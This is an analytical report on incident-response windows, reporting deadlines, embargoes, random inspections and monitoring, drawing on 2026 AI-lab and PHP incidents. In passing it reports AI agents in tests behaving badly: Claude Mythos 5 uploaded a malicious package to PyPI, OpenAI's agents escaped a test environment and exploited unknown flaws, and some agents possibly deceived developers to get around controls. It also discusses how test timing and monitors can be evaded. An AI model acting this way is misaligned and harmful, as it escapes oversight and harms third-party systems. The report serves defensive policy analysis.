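The quickest containment in these cases came from an outside party, PyPI, a public store of Python software. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious program there, and 15 systems ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. PyPI did not know that the program came from an AI test.

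### Legal deadlines

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting incidents. The table gives them in simplified form, as they stood in early 2026.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025 |
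| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for those models (voluntary) | The same | First report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
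| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws under attack, and severe incidents affecting a product's security | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72, final report later | September 2026 |

These deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened. They don't limit how long detection takes. If any of them had applied to Anthropic's January case, it would have run from August.

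A duty to report an incident is also different from a duty to contain it, so a company could send every report on time while the harm continued. Some of these laws do require action. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to correct, disable or withdraw a system that breaks its rules, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix flaws without delay, but neither sets a deadline in hours. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they would respond to a critical incident, but sets no deadline for stopping one.

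A report reduces exposure only if someone who receives it can help, for example by warning other victims. A 15-day deadline is far too long for that when attackers take 20 hours to get from break-in to ransom. The deadline does suit a regulator that wants to learn from incidents and check that companies are following their own safety plans.

The definitions may also leave out incidents like those of 2026. Most of SB 53's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and lawyers could disagree about whether OpenAI's agents did that. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers are divided over whether the EU's AI Act covers a developer's tests at all, and that some argue a research exemption applies.

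In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, was conducting an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had asked both companies for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

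### Reporting flaws before they are fixed

The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting deadline applies even when a flaw under attack has no fix. In October 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the law, dozens of security experts objected in an open letter. They warned that government agencies would collect details of unfixed flaws, which spies and criminals would want to steal and the agencies might use for surveillance. The experts wanted manufacturers to report only after a fix or other protection was available.

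EU legislators kept the deadline but limited what goes into the store and who sees it. Manufacturers have to report only flaws that a malicious attacker is already using, and early reports need only describe the flaw in general terms. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In exceptional cases, the national team can delay passing details to its counterparts in other countries, for instance while an embargo is in force.

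The first of these limits is the legislators' best answer. At least one attacker already knows about each flaw, so secrecy can't protect everybody, and officials may be able to warn likely victims. The limit also keeps down the number of flaws officials hold. Google observed about 11 a month in 2026. At that rate, officials would hold about eight at a time if vendors took three weeks to fix each one. A thief would find far more in Anthropic's backlog of nearly 4,500 reported flaws with no known patch.

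But the eight would be unusually valuable, since every one works against real targets. A general description also protects less than it did in 2023, because a thief with a capable model could work from a leaked warning, as Chainguard did from a hint about PHP. The experts' objection is therefore strongest when only one careful attacker knows of a flaw and the fix will take weeks. It is weak when attacks are already widespread, because a theft would add few new attackers and a warning could help many users.

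The law also leaves a difficult case for AI developers. OpenAI's agents exploited unknown flaws in Artifactory, the software-supply service in its test environment, and OpenAI told Artifactory's maker about the first flaw on 6 July, before the reporting duty took effect. If the same thing happened now, the maker would have to decide whether an agent that escapes from a test counts as a malicious attacker.

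### Whether attackers exploit the response delay

No published case shows that an attacker deliberately exploited an AI company's response delay. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign doesn't mention the attackers choosing particular hours or reacting to bans. OpenAI's agents sometimes waited before acting, but they were waiting for signals from other agents. The Hugging Face break-in happened over a weekend, but the dates depended on when OpenAI restarted its tests.

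A response delay differs from an embargo because the attack itself triggers it. Anyone who reads OpenAI's new rule knows that staff may take an hour to pause a suspicious run. Because that hour follows every alert, it encourages an attacker to work fast but doesn't make one day better than another. Attackers benefit from choosing when to strike only if the delay varies, as it does when fewer staff are on duty at night or when responders are busy with another incident.

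An attacker who expects to lose access soon also has a reason to hurry. Once Anthropic had banned the first accounts in the espionage campaign, the group could guess that it would ban the others too. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the remaining accounts had lost persistence, so the group should have used them immediately, even against less valuable targets. Anthropic could check this by comparing activity on those accounts before and after the first ban. A sharp rise within hours would suggest that the attackers were exploiting the time Anthropic needed to find the rest, especially if activity had been steady before the ban. Anthropic has not published the dates of the bans or data on the activity that followed.

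## Ways to shorten or remove a window

A timed attack needs all four conditions, so defenders can prevent one by breaking any of them:

| Condition | Remedies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is possible now | Filters installed before disclosure; access the developer can withdraw | May reveal the flaw or block legitimate users |
| Procedure holds back the response | Authority agreed beforehand; staff on call | False alarms and wages |
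| The attacker can know or guess the timing | Fewer informed parties; unannounced dates; random checks | Defenders can't prepare |
| Striking then pays better | Continuous monitoring; small, frequent releases | More alerts and updates to handle |

Making harm impossible during the window, or leaving defenders free to respond during it, also ends the exposure. If defenders only hide the window's timing or remove the advantage of exploiting it, an attacker who strikes at an arbitrary moment can still do damage.

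### Protection before disclosure

A network provider that carries a website's traffic can block malicious requests before they reach the site, even while the site runs vulnerable software. The provider can prepare such a filter in secret. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits Cloudflare, Wiz and others with helping to prepare protections before the PHP flaws became public. Fastly, another network provider, built a filter with the hosting company Vercel for a 2025 flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Customers could use it from the day the flaw was disclosed, but had to switch it on themselves.

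*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that a wave of mass website hacks was "largely averted" after the PHP release. Some attacks succeeded, and *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls in four countries. Firewalls sit at the edge of a network, so they may have had no filter in front of them. It is unclear how much the filters helped elsewhere, because many owners also patched quickly or took their sites offline. Comparing break-ins at late-patching sites with and without a filter would give a better answer.

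Filters can't stop every attack. *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities*, from Cloudflare, describes a group of flaws that the company had little advance notice of. Cloudflare could not block several of them at all, and told customers to update their software.

A filter can also reveal the flaw it covers, because anyone who notices what a provider has started to block has a clue about where to look. Fastly warns against deploying one too early. Installing the filter an hour before the announcement reveals less than installing it a week before, but leaves little time to check that it doesn't block ordinary visitors.

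Users can sometimes protect themselves by switching off a feature. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reports that a third PHP flaw became public two days after the October patches. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, it affected only servers with "a very unlikely combination" of settings, so the PHP team left it for the next routine release, 27 days later. Barnes explains that users could turn off the affected feature in the meantime. Those who had already turned it off, as the original advice recommended, were safe.

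Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies led by Chainguard, plans to protect users of open-source software by building hardened versions of vulnerable projects before the vulnerabilities are disclosed. By June 2026 it had developed more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). But if outsiders can download a hardened version before the original project releases its fix, they can compare it with the original to look for the vulnerability. The PHP Foundation made this complaint about Chainguard's early release.

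A developer can make it harder to misuse an AI model by withdrawing access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) starts from the problem that the same abilities help both defenders and attackers. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes OpenAI's answer, which is to give vetted users tiered access to more capable and permissive models. OpenAI plans to include government bodies, companies that protect many customers, and smaller operators of critical infrastructure.

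Closing one abusive account doesn't affect the other defenders, whereas the suspension of Fable 5 in June also cut off partners who were using Mythos 5 to protect their systems. But the developer first has to notice the abuse, and closing the account doesn't take back an attack program the user has already obtained.

### Authority agreed beforehand

An organisation can decide before an emergency who may roll back or switch off a model, and on what grounds. The best evidence that this would save time comes from PHP rather than from an AI developer. The PHP Foundation blames part of the two-year delay on a security team that had to reach consensus. If five people each have an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all five will accept it 33 per cent of the time, and at least three will accept it 94 per cent of the time. Real colleagues influence one another, so the difference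 is probably smaller. A majority can also approve a bad fix more easily. The PHP team is still changing its process, so we can't yet compare results before and after the change.

How much evidence a stop should require depends on what it costs. If *p* is the chance that an alert is real, *H* the harm a stop would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping, the person on duty should stop the system when

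*pH* > *C*

Suppose an escaped agent would do 200 units of harm. If pausing an internal test does 1 unit of harm, the engineer should pause it whenever the chance of an escape is above 0.5 per cent. If switching off a public model does 50 units, the engineer should do so only when the chance is above 25 per cent. A developer could therefore let any on-call engineer pause a test alone, but require a second opinion, available within minutes, before anyone switches off a public model.

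Rolling a model back usually disrupts customers less than switching it off, because they keep a working version. OpenAI rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o, for example. But a rollback that removes one weakness may bring back another that the newer version had fixed.

Authority to act helps only if someone is awake to use it. Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Few open-source projects can afford that. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes PHP's team as a small group of volunteers and contractors. The Foundation says that without its funding, several people could not have worked on the October flaws full time, through weekends and eventually around the clock.

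Projects could share the cost. SC Media reports that Akrites, a coalition launched by the Linux Foundation, is setting up a shared incident response team. Such a team would know about unfixed flaws in many projects, which would make it an attractive target for spies. It could also face several emergencies at once. Barnes reports that Chainguard's Dan Lorenc says his company handles hundreds of disclosures every day.

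### Keeping the timing secret

The simplest way to hide a date is to tell fewer people. A coordinator can choose which distributors to tell but has no control over who finds the flaw, and Moussouris points out that every finder joins the embargo and raises the odds of a leak. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all knew about the PHP flaws before the team had invited anyone else.

Developers can also publish a patch while disguising its purpose. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Moussouris, who helped gather the companies involved, recalls that their patches fixed the flaw in a way that took some skill to work out. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public while users installed the patches, but the security firm Matasano accidentally published the details 13 days later. A disguise would probably fail sooner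 now that AI can examine every change cheaply.

### Random checks

Inspectors can keep the date of a check secret more easily than a group of vendors can, because fewer people have to prepare for it. If an inspector makes one check in ten days and an attack takes one day, an attacker who knows the date of the check can avoid it by picking another day. If the inspector chooses the day at random and keeps it secret, the check has a 1 in 10 chance of catching the attack, whichever day the attacker picks.

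With checks on *k* different days, the probability is *k*/10, so the inspector needs five checks to catch half of these attacks. If the inspector draws each day independently, so the same day can come up twice, the probability is 1 − 0.9^*k*. Six checks then catch 47 per cent and seven catch 52 per cent.

Longer attacks are easier to catch:

| Length of attack | Checks needed to catch at least half | Chance of catching it |
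|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | 50% |
| 2 days | 3 | 53% |
| 3 days | 2 | 53% |
| 5 days | 1 | 50% |

These figures assume that the attacker can't see the checks. An attacker who sees the only check on day 3 can safely strike on day 4. An attacker who always waits for the check finds a safe day nine times out of ten and is never caught.

The inspector can remove this advantage by making a new random choice each morning, with a 1/10 chance of checking that day. The attacker then can't use earlier checks to predict later ones. But 35 per cent of ten-day periods will have no check, which helps an attacker who needs a long time. Kempe and colleagues found the same weakness in independent random patrols.

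Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines it as a model of an inspector who verifies that another party is keeping a legal obligation, such as a treaty, that it may want to break. Ideally, the inspections deter violations. The field began with arms control in the 1960s and later spread to auditing and environmental surveillance, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). The Los Angeles airport police applied similar reasoning to their checkpoints.

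Avenhaus also applies the theory to ticket checks on public transport, where it helps decide how much effort to spend on checking. For instance, if a ticket costs 3 and the fine is 60, checking slightly more than 5 per cent of journeys makes buying a ticket cheaper, on average, than travelling without one.

Penalties like this work less well against anonymous attackers. Someone who would gain 10 from misusing a model and lose only an account worth 1 if caught will still try unless the chance of being caught is above 91 per cent. Against such attackers, a random check is mainly useful if it stops the attack in time.

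### Continuous monitoring and frequent releases

Continuous monitoring leaves the attacker no unmonitored period to aim for. It can shorten detection, but it can also lengthen triage because staff have to handle the alerts. If a monitor checks 100,000 tasks a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff get 100 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, these take 25 hours of work a day, and a real alert may have to wait behind them.

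Continuous searches for flaws have the same drawback. The PHP Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but the flaws became its top priority only after Calif's report in August, which suggests a single search isn't enough. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 flaws, but it also had to check over 100 other reports that were mistaken, repeated earlier ones or described problems it couldn't reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision.

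More frequent releases shorten the wait for finished fixes. A fix completed at a random time waits an average of 14 days if releases come every 28 days, and three and a half days if they come weekly. The third PHP flaw waited almost the full four weeks because it became public a day after the original date of the October release.

But if a customer spends two days testing each release, moving from 13 releases a year to 52 raises its testing time from 26 days to 104. Customers who can't automate the tests may start skipping releases. Small releases also make patch diffing easier, because a security fix stands out more among three changes than among 300.

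### OpenAI's five-stage plan

In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a process for handling critical flaws that affect many products at once. It combines several of these remedies and grew out of the response to the PHP flaws. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the five stages:

| Stage | Who takes part | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm and fix | Maintainers, researchers, technical partners | Confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix |
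| 2. Head start | Selected distributors, hosting companies, security vendors | Adapt the fix to older versions, test temporary protections, write filters |
| 3. Government | National and international agencies | Join the response |
| 4. Wider notice | More distributors, providers and operators | Prepare once the fix and disclosure plans are settled |
| 5. After release | Responders and operators | Publish guidance and help with installation |

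During the first stage, AI models also search for ways around the fix and for related flaws. In the PHP case, the agencies at the third stage included the White House's Super Intelligence Force and CISA.

Early access depends on an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Maintainers make the final decision. Each participant receives only the information its job requires, which may range from signs of an attack in network logs to a working exploit. The group reconsiders the timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers use it, a public patch reveals it, or stalled repairs put users at greater risk.

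Adding most participants late should reduce leaks. At the earlier invented risk of 0.1 per cent a day for each company, if 100 companies all join a 65-day embargo at the start, the chance that none leaks is less than 1 per cent. If ten join at the start and 90 join for the last five days, that chance rises to 33 per cent, though a leak is still twice as likely as not.

The PHP release illustrates the remaining problem. Krazit writes that the process was in some ways a model of how researchers and AI companies can cooperate, but that it broke down "at the moment of truth". Moussouris's warning about adding parties applies most strongly to the fourth stage, when the group is largest. OpenAI accepts that even limited details can reveal a flaw.

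The conditions for changing the timetable could also lead to another dispute like the one between Chainguard and PHP over whether failed attempts count as exploitation. Barnes argues that if they did, no embargo could last, because "someone is always probing". Participants could avoid this by agreeing in advance what evidence justifies a change and who decides.

Leaving the final decision to maintainers fits Fox's view that disclosure has to remain a human process based on trust, but it also assumes they have time to run that process. After the release, the Foundation mainly asked organisations that depend on PHP for money. A project run by two volunteers could hardly manage five stages and dozens of companies without outside help.

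Involving governments before most distributors is harder to justify. Officials can alert operators of critical systems, but they could also leak the flaw or use it for spying, as security experts warned during the debate over the EU's reporting rules. Telling only the agencies with a specific protective task would fit OpenAI's criteria better.

OpenAI has left several questions open, including how long embargoes should last, how to repair old versions that no longer receive updates, and whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a flaw to patch their own systems after losing administrative access. Its long-term aim is constant scanning of the whole internet, which would alert owners to vulnerable systems or patch them automatically. That could almost remove the patch gap, but anyone who took over a system with the power to patch other people's computers could use it to attack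 those computers.

### When defenders need to know the date

Keeping the timing secret hinders attackers, but defenders often need to know it to prepare. How serious this conflict is depends on how many people have to act together.

Many system owners have to install a patch themselves, so telling them in advance when it will be released can shorten the window. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, reports that PHP announced the day and hour of its release so that users could prepare, without naming the flaws or the affected versions. Suppose an owner with a day's notice installs the patch two hours after release, and an owner without notice takes 24 hours. If attackers need 30 minutes to turn the patch into an attack, notice cuts the exposure from 23.5 hours to 1.5.

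But notice is also a hint, and a hint was enough for Chainguard to find a matching flaw overnight. If an attacker did the same as soon as the notice appeared, every site would be exposed for another 24.5 hours. Let *s* be the share of owners who use the notice to prepare and *c* the chance that it leads an attacker to the flaw. Notice reduces the average exposure if

22*s* > 24.5*c*

If 80 per cent of owners prepare, notice is worthwhile as long as *c* is below about 72 per cent. If only 20 per cent prepare, *c* has to be below 18 per cent. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, according to Arghire, so a large share of owners may pay little attention to announcements. In that case, notice protects careful owners at the expense of careless ones. Owners who take their sites offline until the patch arrives avoid the extra risk.

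One possible compromise is to announce the day but not the hour. Redmond notes that Node.js, another system for running web servers, had announced a security release for the same day without confirming a time. Defenders could still have staff available, though they might have to wait all day. In the PHP case, hiding the hour would probably have achieved little, because mass attacks began only after the patch came out.

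A surprise evaluation needs far less coordination. A developer can test its own hosted model without telling customers, and only the testers have to know the date. If outsiders can't see the tests, someone who secretly alters a tool can't time the change for just after a test.

Keeping test dates secret stops helping if an outside attacker can see when each test happens, for instance because the tool's own records show unusual activity. If the gaps between tests are random and average 90 days, an attacker who acts just after each test still has an average of 90 days before the next one, so the developer has to test more often to shorten the window. A secret date also doesn't help against a model that recognises a test by its content.

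Staff may mistake a surprise evaluation for a real attack. Responding gives them good practice but could distract them from an actual attack. To arrive unannounced, outside evaluators would need permanent access, which an attacker could steal. One developer can manage these problems, so unannounced dates suit evaluations better than they suit patches that thousands of organisations have to install.

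### Faster fixes and less testing

Releasing a fix sooner shortens the embargo, but an incomplete fix starts a new period of exposure. One of PHP's security staff told Barnes that the same mistake could appear in many places and that missing even one would be a problem. The October patches missed something, though nobody has shown that haste was the cause.

Say a fix has a 40 per cent chance of being incomplete if the developer releases it untested, and that every three days of testing halve this chance. An incomplete fix leaves users exposed for another 27 days, as with PHP's third flaw. If attackers are already using the original flaw, each day of testing adds a day of exposure, and the expected total after *t* days is

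*t* + 27 × 0.4 × 0.5^(*t*/3)

Expected exposure is 10.8 days with no testing, 8.3 days with four days of testing and 11.1 days with ten, so about four days is best. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an attacker knows the flaw, each day of testing adds only 0.1 days of expected exposure, and the best length rises to about two weeks. Developers should therefore shorten their tests when an attack begins, but rarely skip them. Using AI models to look for ways around the fix, as OpenAI proposes, could make a short test as informative as a longer one.
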